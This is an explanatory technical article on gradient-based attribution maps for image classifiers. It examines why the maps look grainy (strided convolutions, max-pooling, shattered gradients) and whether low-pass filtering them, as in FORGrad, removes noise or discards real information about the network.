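# Low-pass filtering of gradient attribution maps for image classifiers

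## Gradient attribution maps and spatial frequency

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". An attribution map assigns each pixel a number that estimates how much it mattered to one of those scores. Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap over the picture and use it to find out, for example, whether a network that labels cows correctly depends on the cow or on the grass around it. Many attribution methods start from the gradient of the class score, because the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients and can produce one for an image in a fraction of a second.

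Gradient maps look grainy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat et al., 2017) observed that they often highlight pixels that look randomly selected to a human, but left the explanation open. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel et al., 2024) argues that most of the grain is an artifact of the network's architecture, and its method, FORGrad, removes it with a low-pass filter. The opposing view is that a smoothed map misrepresents the network because it describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

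### Maps built from the gradient

Let S(x) be the score the network gives one class on image x, and let gᵢ(x) = ∂S/∂xᵢ be its derivative with respect to pixel i. This derivative measures how fast the score changes when pixel i changes by a tiny amount.

Reading gᵢ as importance is motivated by linear models, where S(x) = w·x + b and the size of each weight in w shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a linear function approximates it close to any given image: S(x + ε) ≈ S(x) + ε·g(x). The gradient takes the place of the weights. Their map, now known as Saliency (or VanillaGrad), is the absolute value |gᵢ(x)|. For colour images, which have three derivatives per pixel, they keep the largest absolute value. Computing the map takes one backward pass through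 the network.

Most later methods are variations on this:

- Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value, xᵢ·gᵢ(x). In a linear model this is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. A pixel with value zero can never show up, so if black is zero, a black ball on a white background stays dark in the map.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, often all black, to the real image: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.
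- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise εₖ added: (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ).
- SquareGrad squares each of those noisy gradients before averaging: (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)².
- VarGrad takes their variance: Varₖ[gᵢ(x + εₖ)].
- Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass. At each ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), ordinary backpropagation passes the signal R back wherever the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals, so what goes back is R · 1[unit active] · 1[R > 0].

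Integrated Gradients addresses a defect in Saliency, which can give no credit to an input that changes the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and so is the Saliency attribution. Integrating the gradient along the path from x = 0 to x = 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′), the difference in score between the input x and the baseline x′. The method requires between 20 and 300 gradient computations per image.

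SquareGrad is easily confused with a different quantity that has a similar name. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, as in the formula above. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the average. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so SquareGrad is VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Where the noisy gradients mostly cancel out, SquareGrad and VarGrad are nearly equal.

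### Black-box methods and Grad-CAM

All of the methods above are white-box methods, which need access to the network's internals. A black-box method only changes the input and measures the output. The simplest is Occlusion, introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes.

Covering one patch at a time misses cases where several regions matter together, so later methods disturb many regions at once. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image x by N random masks Mₖ, runs the network f on each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighted by the outputs. The score of pixel i is Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ)·Mₖ(i), divided by N times the average mask value, where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Sobol also perturbs many regions at random and scores them with tools from sensitivity analysis.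 HSIC, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), uses a statistical measure of dependence.

Petsiuk and colleagues draw the masks for RISE on a small grid and enlarge them to the size of the image by interpolation, partly because masking pixels independently can change the network's output erratically. They note that this makes the resulting map smooth. A RISE map can therefore show little pixel-level detail, however the network uses individual pixels, so its smoothness isn't evidence that the network ignores them.

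Grad-CAM falls in between, and Muzellec and colleagues call it a gray-box method. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and enlarges the result to the image's size. The map is coarse because that layer has low spatial resolution.

The practical appeal of white-box methods is speed. Muzellec and colleagues timed the methods on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using a convolutional network called ResNet50 and an Nvidia T4 graphics card:

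| Method | Type | Seconds for 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | white-box | 0.73 |
| Saliency | white-box | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | gray-box | 5.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | white-box | 8.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | white-box | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | white-box | 46.6 |
| Occlusion | black-box | 368 |
| HSIC | black-box | 456 |
| Sobol | black-box | 578 |
| RISE | black-box | 626 |

RISE takes about 800 times as long as Saliency. A fast operation that could make a plain gradient map as good as a RISE map would save a lot of computing time.

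### Spatial frequency and the low-pass filter

Spatial frequency is how fast values change from pixel to pixel across a map. Take a row of eight scores:

17, 9.8, 13, 4.2, 9, 4.2, 13, 9.8

The jagged row is the sum of a constant 10, a slow wave of height 4, and a fast alternation of +3, −3, +3, −3. The slow wave completes one cycle over the whole row, and the alternation completes four, which is the most that eight pixels can hold.

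The discrete Fourier transform splits any row of values into waves. For N values aₙ, it computes Aₖ = Σₙ aₙ·e^(−2πikn/N), where the magnitude of Aₖ is the strength of the wave with k cycles across the row. The inverse transform rebuilds the original values exactly. In a two-dimensional map, the waves can run in any direction, and plots usually put the lowest frequencies in the middle.

A low-pass filter transforms the map, sets every wave faster than some cut-off σ to zero, and transforms back. With a cut-off of two cycles, the row above loses its alternation and becomes

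14, 12.8, 10, 7.2, 6, 7.2, 10, 12.8

which is the slow wave around 10. A low σ means strong filtering.

In that example, the filter seems to reveal a pattern that the jaggedness had hidden. The result is different for a row with a single peak: 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A single peak contains every frequency in equal strength, and the same filter turns the row into roughly 5, 2.4, −1, −0.4, 1, −0.4, −1, 2.4. (The right-hand end rises because the transform treats the row as a loop.) If the network depended on only that one pixel, the filter has spread its score over neighbours that had no effect, and made some of their scores negative. The filter does the same arithmetic whether or not the high-frequency part of the map is noise, but it helps only when that part is noise.

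### Spatial frequency and function frequency

Function frequency is how fast the model's output rises and falls as pixel values change. It is easy to confuse with spatial frequency, but it describes differences in the network's behaviour between slightly different images, rather than differences between neighbouring pixels within one map.

Two toy models on a row of eight pixels illustrate the difference between the spatial frequency of a gradient map and how rapidly the gradient changes as the image changes. The first model computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + … − x₈. Its gradient alternates between +1 and −1, which is the highest spatial frequency a row of pixels can have, but it is the same for every image. The second model computes sin(100·m), where m is the average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Its gradient has the same value at every pixel, so the map is flat, but changing the average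 brightness by about 3% of the range reverses the sign of the whole map.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby images. With noise of about 10% of the range, this cancels the second model's gradient almost entirely but doesn't change the first's. A low-pass filter averages a single gradient over nearby pixels, which preserves the second model's gradient. It removes the first model's alternating gradient, even though the alternation is all that model computes.

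In real networks, however, there is good evidence that gradients change rapidly between nearly identical images. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph in small steps into a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every step correctly, but the derivative for one pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. They concluded that an average of gradients over nearby images is more meaningful than the gradient at a single image. That may well be right, but the argument concerns function frequency and gives no direct reason to smooth a map across its pixels.

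### Scoring a map

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model relies on. Researchers cannot measure it directly because, as Hooker and colleagues remark, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. They use proxies instead, nearly all of which involve changing pixels and observing the output.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion overwrites pixels with a baseline value, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map scores the right pixels highest, the probability drops sharply early on. The deletion score D is the area under that curve, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and takes the area under the rising curve, so a high insertion score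 I is good. A perfect map would have I close to 1 and D close to 0.

With equal steps the area is just an average. Suppose that a network's outputs during deletion are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.425, and that during insertion they are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.6. The insertion minus deletion score is

F = I − D = 0.6 − 0.425 = 0.175.

Muzellec and colleagues call F "faithfulness", and FORGrad picks the cut-off that maximises it. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) calls the same quantity "overall" and uses it as a tie-breaker when insertion and deletion disagree. F depends only on how the scores rank the pixels, so squaring every score in a map of positive values does not change it.

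F also depends on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may mistake an oval patch restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they use a blurred canvas for insertion. A deeper problem is that partly erased pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but the same architecture reached 63.53% when trained from scratch on the damaged pictures. Most of the drop therefore came from the mismatch with the training data rather than from lost information, and a falling deletion curve doesn't separate these two effects.

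μFidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as follows. Pick a random set of pixels T of fixed size, set those pixels to a baseline, and note how far the output drops. Add up the map's scores for the same pixels. Repeat for many random sets, and compute the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

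μF = corr over T of ( Σ_{i∈T} φᵢ(x), f(x) − f(x with T at baseline) ),

where φᵢ(x) is the map's score for pixel i. High is good. The number of possible sets is astronomical, so any reported value is an estimate from a sample, and the size of the sets is a choice (15% of the image in *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020)). That work also degraded its networks step by step, by randomising them, and found that μFidelity barely moved. This is how the measure should behave, since a map can describe a bad model accurately.

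The stability score, which some papers call sensitivity, is the distance between the map for an image and the map for the same image with a little random noise added, often averaged over several noisy copies. It does not use the model's output. Lower scores are better because two nearly identical images with the same output should have nearly the same explanation. But a method that returned the same map for every image would score zero, the best possible score, and with an ordinary distance the score also shrinks when a method's values are small. Muzellec and colleagues report 0.67 for Saliency on ResNet50 and 0.003 for VarGrad. Unless the maps are on a common scale, a gap that wide may be due as much to scale as to stability.

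## Measuring the fine detail in a map and tracing it to network layers

How grainy a map looks depends partly on its colour scale and its size on the page, so researchers need to measure the grain numerically to compare methods or to find the layers that produce it.

### From a spectrum to a single number

Muzellec and colleagues calculate theirs from the map's Fourier transform:

1. Transform the map and keep the amplitude (strength) of each wave, ignoring its phase (where its peaks fall).
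2. Average the amplitudes over many images. They used 1,000.
3. Place the lowest frequency at the centre and average the amplitudes around each ring. Waves on the same ring have the same frequency and differ only in direction. The result is a curve of amplitude against frequency, called the Fourier signature.
4. Fit a straight line to the curve. The slope of that line is the power/frequency slope.

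Amplitude usually falls as frequency rises, so the slope is usually negative. The closer it is to zero, the more fine detail the map has. Muzellec and colleagues define the slope this way but later use "lower" inconsistently, both for white-box maps, which have more fine detail, and for networks whose gradients have less. The terms "flatter" for a slope closer to zero and "steeper" for a more negative one are clearer.

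Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use the average frequency instead of a fitted line. They square the amplitudes to get power, average over rings, and scale the result so that it adds up to 1. The expected frequency is then

EF = Σ ω · S(ω),

where S(ω) is the share of the power at frequency ω. Here are two made-up spectra with five frequencies each:

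| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling spectrum | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Flat spectrum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

For the falling spectrum, EF = 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.85. A line fitted to the same five numbers has a slope of −0.115, and for the flat spectrum the slope is 0. When the power adds up to 1, EF determines the slope, which in this example is always (EF − 2)/10. The two measures differ in practice because one group fits its line to amplitudes and the other averages over power, which gives more weight to the strongest waves.

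Another difference is that Mehrpanah and colleagues replace every pixel's value with its rank before transforming the map, because the size of a gradient can be uninformative. Ranking keeps a few huge values from dominating the spectrum, but it also magnifies tiny ones. If a map has one strong smooth patch and barely visible static everywhere else, ranking spreads the static over most of the scale, so EF will be high even though the map looks clean as a heatmap.

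Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't require a Fourier transform. The jagged row of eight scores from the low-pass filter example has a total variation of 40.8, and its filtered version has 14.8. Total variation grows with the size of the scores, so Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), who used it to measure noise in maps from hidden layers, first subtract the mean and divide by the mean absolute value. That gives 12.6 for the jagged row and 6.2 for the filtered one. Total variation depends on how far the scores rise and fall, but not on how abruptly. A rise from 0 to 10 counts as 10 whether it takes one pixel or ten, although the abrupt rise has much more high-frequency power.

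The slope and EF can't distinguish precise detail from noise because step 1 discards the phase. A single bright pixel on an empty map has a flat spectrum, and random static also has one on average, so the two differ only in phase.

### White-box maps have more high-frequency power

Muzellec and colleagues found that white-box maps for ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet50, had more high-frequency power than black-box maps, with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in between. White-box methods also tended to have lower faithfulness scores, and the researchers suggest that the fine detail in their maps lowers those scores.

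The difference in the spectra is real, but RISE and Grad-CAM maps are smooth partly because of how they are computed. Grad-CAM, for instance, starts from a 7×7 map, which can't represent frequencies above three or four cycles across the image. So the comparison doesn't establish that the extra detail in white-box maps is an error.

EF gives broadly similar results for the methods that use gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 images for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. In their units, which are useful only for comparison, the plain gradient scored 0.263, Integrated Gradients 0.253, SmoothGrad 0.247 and guided backpropagation 0.294. They print 1.133 for Grad-CAM, but they also give its distance from the plain gradient as 0.130, so the intended value is almost certainly 0.133. The order differs for a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of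 ImageNet, where the plain gradient scored 0.390, Grad-CAM 0.293 and SmoothGrad 0.286.

### How a strided convolution makes a checkerboard

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image or feature map and outputs a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions. A stride of 2 halves the output's width and height, a common way to shrink feature maps.

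Herdt and colleagues give a minimal example of what this does to the gradient. Take a 16×16 image, and apply the kernel

(1, 1; 1, −1)

with a stride of 2. The kernel is two pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so its stops never overlap. There are 64 of them, and each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights. Now add up all 64 outputs and take the gradient of the sum with respect to the image. Each pixel's derivative is simply the weight it met. The top left corner of the gradient is

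| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

and the pattern continues over the whole image, with −1 at 64 of the 256 pixels. The values of the pixels play no part in this. Herdt and colleagues used an image of ones, but any picture would give the same gradient, because a convolution is linear.

This pattern is the sum of four waves of equal strength: a constant, alternating columns, alternating rows, and a checkerboard. Three quarters of its power is therefore in waves that change sign at every pixel, the highest frequency the grid can represent. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, so its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the gradient would be flat there.

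Larger kernels overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A 3×3 kernel that moves two pixels at a time applies four of its nine weights to some pixels, two to others and only one to the rest. For a 7×7 kernel with the same stride, the counts are 16, 12 and 9, so the imbalance is smaller.

The worst case is a 1×1 kernel with a stride of 2, which common versions of both ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that such a layer uses only a quarter of its input pixels, on a fixed grid, and passes gradient only to those pixels. They demonstrated the effect by trying to recover a picture from a network's hidden activations. They started from random noise and used the gradient to adjust the new picture until it produced the same activations as the original. The effect added noise to the picture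 recovered from an ordinary ResNet34, which they compared with a ResNet34 that shrinks its feature maps by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Neither network was trained, so neither could have learned to depend on the grid.

### How max-pooling makes isolated peaks

Pooling layers also shrink feature maps. Max-pooling outputs the largest value in each small window, and average-pooling outputs the mean. Suppose a 2×2 window contains the values 3, 7, 1 and 4, and the gradient arriving at its output is 8. Max-pooling passes the whole 8 back to the pixel with value 7 and nothing to the other three. Average-pooling passes 2 back to each of the four.

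The max-pooled gradient is a correct derivative, because a tiny change to the pixels with values 3, 1 and 4 would leave the output at 7. But across a feature map it has one isolated peak per window, which adds a lot of high-frequency power. The average-pooled gradient is constant within each window, so it has much less power at the highest frequencies. Unlike a strided convolution, which imposes the same grid on every picture, max-pooling puts each peak at the largest value in its window, so a small change in the picture can move it.

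### Tests layer by layer

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether these mechanisms are strong enough to matter in a full-size network by recording the gradient at every layer of a ResNet50V2, from the prediction back to the input. They compared a network trained on ImageNet, an untrained copy, and a version with average-pooling in place of the downsampling operations.

In the group of layers nearest the prediction, the trained network's gradient showed no strong artifact. A checkerboard appeared once the gradient had passed back through a downsampling step, and the high-frequency content grew towards the input. The untrained network showed nearly the same pattern, which is good evidence that it comes from the architecture rather than from training. With average-pooling, the slopes were steeper throughout, although a little power remained at the highest frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues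 think this remaining power may come from striding elsewhere in the network.

Muzellec and colleagues also report that the slope jumps at each step between blocks (groups of layers that work at one resolution). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the feature maps on the two sides of a step have different sizes, so their Fourier signatures have different lengths. They warn against comparing slopes between blocks. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem, but the average-pooled ResNet in that comparison had lost both its strided convolutions and its max-pooling, so either change could explain its smoother gradients.

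The older network VGG16 allows a cleaner test because all its convolutions have a stride of 1 and only max-pooling shrinks its feature maps. After each max-pooling layer, the Fourier signature of the gradient rose towards the high frequencies. The convolutions then smoothed the gradient as it travelled back through the trained network. When Muzellec and colleagues substituted average-pooling, the gradient after a pooling layer had even less high-frequency power than the gradient after a convolution. The untrained VGG16 had slightly flatter slopes than the trained one, so training seems to have removed a little of the gradient's fine detail.

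They also varied the stride of the max-pooling in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1, where the windows overlap and the map keeps its resolution, introduced less high-frequency content than a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. One likely reason is that isolated peaks already have a flat spectrum, so spacing them further apart can't make it much flatter. However, changing the stride also changes the size of every later feature map, which again makes it difficult to compare slopes.

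### The pooling layers in ResNet50V2

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max-pooling is a primary source of the artifacts. They locate it between the blocks of ResNet50V2, where the layer's name is misleading. Their networks probably come from Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, because they refer to the pooling layers in their VGG16 by the Keras name, MaxPooling2D.

In the Keras code for ResNet50V2, a block that shrinks its feature map splits into two branches. One contains a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 2. The other, the shortcut, contains a MaxPooling2D layer with a stride of 2 and a window of 1. Because each window holds only one pixel, this layer just subsamples the map, keeping every second pixel of every second row. In the backward pass, a quarter of the positions receive gradient through both branches, and the rest receive it only through the convolution.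 Debian's *resnet common*, a copy of the older code, contains the same pooling line, so this behavior is not new to a recent release.

The layout of ResNet50V2 in Keras has three such blocks, at the ends of the groups named conv2, conv3 and conv4. The only max-pooling layer that compares pixels is near the input, where a 3×3 window with a stride of 2 follows a 7×7 convolution with the same stride. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the five downsampling steps are:

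| Downsampling step | Width of the map before it | Its grid repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution | 224 | 2 pixels of the picture |
| 3×3 max-pooling | 112 | 4 pixels |
| Last block of conv2 | 56 | 8 pixels |
| Last block of conv3 | 28 | 16 pixels |
| Last block of conv4 | 14 | 32 pixels |

The last column matters for any attempt to filter out the grain. A pattern that alternates from one position to the next in a deep layer is high-frequency at that layer, but each position covers many pixels of the image, so the pattern has a lower frequency at the input. The grid from conv4, for example, repeats only seven times across the image.

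The result for ResNet50V2 is therefore mostly evidence about striding. Even in VGG16, max-pooling introduced less high-frequency content when it skipped no positions. Average-pooling shrinks the map just as much as max-pooling, so shrinking alone isn't the cause either. The source is better described as downsampling that treats positions unequally, by skipping some or by selecting one and ignoring its neighbours. Consistent with this, Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient was also useful for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that has no max-pooling and shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions.

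### Shattered gradients

Another explanation often given for noisy maps comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* by Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017). They wanted to explain why very deep networks are so hard to train without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the signal can bypass the layer. They built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

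With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next. A 50-layer network with skip connections was in between. This loss of similarity between nearby gradients is called shattering. It reportedly happens in a similar way in convolutional networks on real data.

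They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network on which every unit is active. In a freshly initialised network, a typical input activates half of the units in each layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both inputs in a typical pair. A path through L layers is then active for one input with probability (1/2)ᴸ and for both inputs with probability (1/4)ᴸ. The correlation between the two gradients is the second probability divided by the first, or (1/2)ᴸ, which is below 0.001 at ten layers.

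Skip connections alone slow the decay to (3/4)ᴸ, which is still exponential. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, slows it to roughly 1/√L. For a 100-layer network with both, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled to a tenth.

These correlations are all between gradients at different inputs, so they measure function frequency rather than spatial frequency. The small test network has only one input variable, so it has no neighbouring pixels. Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis also applies only before training, and they expect shattering to decrease once training begins.

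Shattering is therefore a good explanation of why a gradient map might change erratically from one image to a nearly identical one, but it doesn't explain why a single map is grainy without a further argument. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer one for images, whose neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and trace the sharp changes to ReLU.

### Batch normalisation and skip connections

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the effect of skip connections and batch normalisation on Imagenette with four trained networks: a plain one, one with skip connections, one with batch normalisation and one with both. Batch normalisation considerably increased the high-frequency power of the gradient map, and skip connections increased it slightly. Given their large effect on shattering, both might have been expected to make maps smoother instead.

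The effect of batch normalisation can be partly reconciled with the earlier work. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in a deep network without skip connections or batch normalisation, many units are either always on or always off. These units respond to most inputs in the same way, which keeps the gradients similar. Batch normalisation makes most units active for about half of the inputs. This uses the network more efficiently, but without skip connections it also breaks up the pattern of activity until it resembles white noise. Batch normalisation preserves the correlations only when used with skip connections.

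No similar explanation reconciles the results for skip connections, which strongly reduce shattering at initialisation but do not smooth the maps of trained networks. Similarly, shattering gets exponentially worse with depth in plain networks, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on how quickly the spatial spectrum falls off. They only varied depth between four and seven layers, so the test is narrow, but both results suggest that shattering and grain are largely separate problems.

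The spectra in these experiments also contain narrow spikes at middle frequencies and, for some datasets, a rise at the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect that the rise reflects the network's use of object edges, which are more distinct in the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST than in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Downsampling layers can also produce narrow spikes, at frequencies set by their strides. If a spike stayed at the same frequency for every kind of picture but moved when the stride changed, that would suggest that the layers caused it rather than the edges.

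### Why vision transformers differ

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes all the patches together at the same resolution until the end. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped the ViT less than the convolutional networks. They attribute this to the ViT's smoother gradients and its lack of max-pooling and striding.

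Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the ViT's gradients are smoother. The plain gradient of an ImageNet-trained ViT has an EF of 0.222, against 0.263 for ResNet50. Besides downsampling differently, the ViT uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, which might explain the gap by itself. To test this, they trained two ViTs from scratch on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU. The ReLU version had an EF of 0.239 and the GELU version 0.248, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one their theory predicts. They conclude that the rest of the architecture matters more than the choice of activation function.

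A ViT does have one strided layer, at the input. Cutting a picture into 16×16 patches and applying the same weights to each is a convolution with a 16×16 kernel and a stride of 16. As in the example with the 2×2 kernel, the stops don't overlap, so the kernel covers each pixel only once. The fine detail within a patch therefore depends directly on that layer's weights, and the gradient can change abruptly at the patch borders. The gradient of ResNet50V2 passes back through five downsampling steps instead of one, and this difference may be enough to explain why the ViT's maps are smoother. Muzellec and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer tests only on the convolutional networks, and they leave open the possibility that the remaining high frequencies in transformers have another cause.

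## Deciding whether the fine detail is noise or something the model uses

Strides and pooling produce a checkerboard even in untrained networks, so the pattern isn't learned. But it isn't necessarily noise, because the network also computes its output through those layers. Muzellec and colleagues argue that the high frequencies of a gradient contain almost no information about how the network responds to its input, while Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that they reflect how sharply it responds.

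### The case for calling it noise

The linear approximation behind Saliency predicts how the output f responds to a small change ε in the image: f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ⟨ε, g(x)⟩, where ⟨ε, g⟩ means multiplying the two arrays pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Muzellec and colleagues reasoned that if the high frequencies carried information, removing them would make this prediction worse. Their measure of error is

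ζ(x, σ) = ‖f(x + ε) − (f(x) + ⟨ε, g_σ(x)⟩)‖₂,

where g_σ is the gradient after a low-pass filter with cut-off σ. They divide it by ζ(x, 224), the error of the unfiltered gradient, so a ratio of 1 means that filtering costs no accuracy.

On ResNet50, lowering the cut-off from 224 to 5 kept the error very close to that of the unfiltered gradient, even though a cut-off of 5 keeps well under 1% of the waves in a picture 224 pixels wide. Three arrays with no useful information in them predicted the output worse than the filtered gradients did: all zeros, the real gradient with its pixels shuffled, and uniform random noise.

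The zeros were there to check that not just any smooth map would do. An empty map is a weak check of that, so for ConvNeXt and the ViT, Muzellec and colleagues added a better one, a map of Gaussian blobs at random positions. Its error was at least twice that of the most heavily filtered gradient. They put the errors of the zero and shuffled gradients an order of magnitude higher than that of the filtered one. (The formula printed with these extra results subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it. This is almost certainly a misprint, since with a minus sign the zero gradient should have done better than the real one.)

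Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency content is non-informative and can be considered noise. In their conference talk, they said, "High-frequencies are artifacts." In one passage of the paper's appendix, they claim only that high frequencies are less informative than low ones.

### The result depends on the perturbation

Waves of different frequencies cancel out when multiplied pixel by pixel and added up. It therefore makes no difference to the sum whether the filter acts on the gradient or on the perturbation:

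⟨ε, g_σ⟩ = ⟨ε_σ, g⟩.

If g_high and ε_high are the parts of g and ε that the filter removes, then filtering changes the prediction by exactly ⟨ε_high, g_high⟩. When ε is smooth, this change is zero for every network, even one that depends heavily on fine detail.

A low-pass filter reduces the gradient of the alternating toy model, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − … − x₈, to zero, so the filtered gradient predicts that no perturbation will change the output. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 does leave the output unchanged, but raising the odd pixels by 0.1 and lowering the even ones by 0.1 increases it by 0.8. A test using only the first perturbation would make the high frequencies look worthless, although they are all that this model uses.

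The experiment is hard to interpret because Muzellec and colleagues do not say how they chose ε, mentioning only "different values of ε". It can't have been a single number added to every pixel, because then shuffling the gradient would not have changed the sum, and the shuffled gradient did badly.

A natural guess is independent random noise at each pixel, with variance s². The expected errors are then easy to work out. Let r² be the mean squared error of the full gradient, which comes from the curvature that no linear prediction can capture. If that error is unrelated to the linear part, the mean squared errors are:

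| Gradient used for the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Full gradient | r² |
| Low frequencies only | r² + s²‖g_high‖² |
| High frequencies only | r² + s²‖g_low‖² |
| Zeros | r² + s²‖g‖² |
| Shuffled gradient | about r² + 2s²‖g‖² |

Under this kind of noise, any part of the true gradient does better than zeros, even the high frequencies alone. Beating the controls therefore shows that the low frequencies are informative, but the high frequencies may be informative too. The experiment needed another control, a gradient with only its high frequencies. Reporting r would also help, because a large r pushes every ratio towards 1. If r = 10 and s‖g_high‖ = 2, the filtered gradient's ratio is only about 1.02, even if g_high is most of the gradient.

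By the same table, the zero gradient can have twice the error of the filtered one only if the low frequencies hold more than three quarters of the gradient's power. For ten times the error, they must hold more than 99% of the power, even though they make up well under 1% of the waves. That would be surprising for gradients that are supposed to be contaminated by high frequencies. It seems more likely that ε was fairly smooth, in which case the identity explains much of the published result.

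### An artifact can be a true derivative

Fine detail in a gradient map can be an artifact of the architecture without being noise. Noise in a photograph is measurement error, and a second photograph would have different noise. Software computes a network's gradient exactly, apart from rounding, and gets the same answer every time. In the 2×2 kernel example from Herdt and colleagues, the architecture produces a grid in which the gradient is −1 at every fourth pixel. Raising one of those pixels lowers the summed output by the predicted amount, so the grid correctly describes the function.

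The grid can still mislead someone who wants to know which parts of a cow matter. If the cow moves one pixel to the right, the grid stays where it is, so different hairs get the −1. The difference in value between one hair and the next therefore depends on where they fall on the grid.

A simple test is to shift the picture by one pixel, compute the gradient again, and shift the map back. Detail that belongs to the cow, unlike detail that belongs to the grid, should then line up with the first map. In the kernel example, averaging over all four possible positions gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at every pixel, which removes the grid. ResNet50V2 would need shifts of up to 31 pixels in each direction, because its coarsest grid repeats every 32 pixels. The averaged map is probably a better guide to the cow, but it describes the average of several shifted copies of the model rather than the model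 itself.

Max-pooling complicates the test because the peaks it produces depend on both the image and the grid. If a peak moves after a shift, the grid could be the cause, or the network could have switched between two nearly equal values.

### The case for treating it as information

Mehrpanah and colleagues question whether the fine detail in a raw gradient is noise. ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so an accurate map of one should look complicated. Smoothing the map hides some of this behaviour and may produce the same map for two networks that behave differently.

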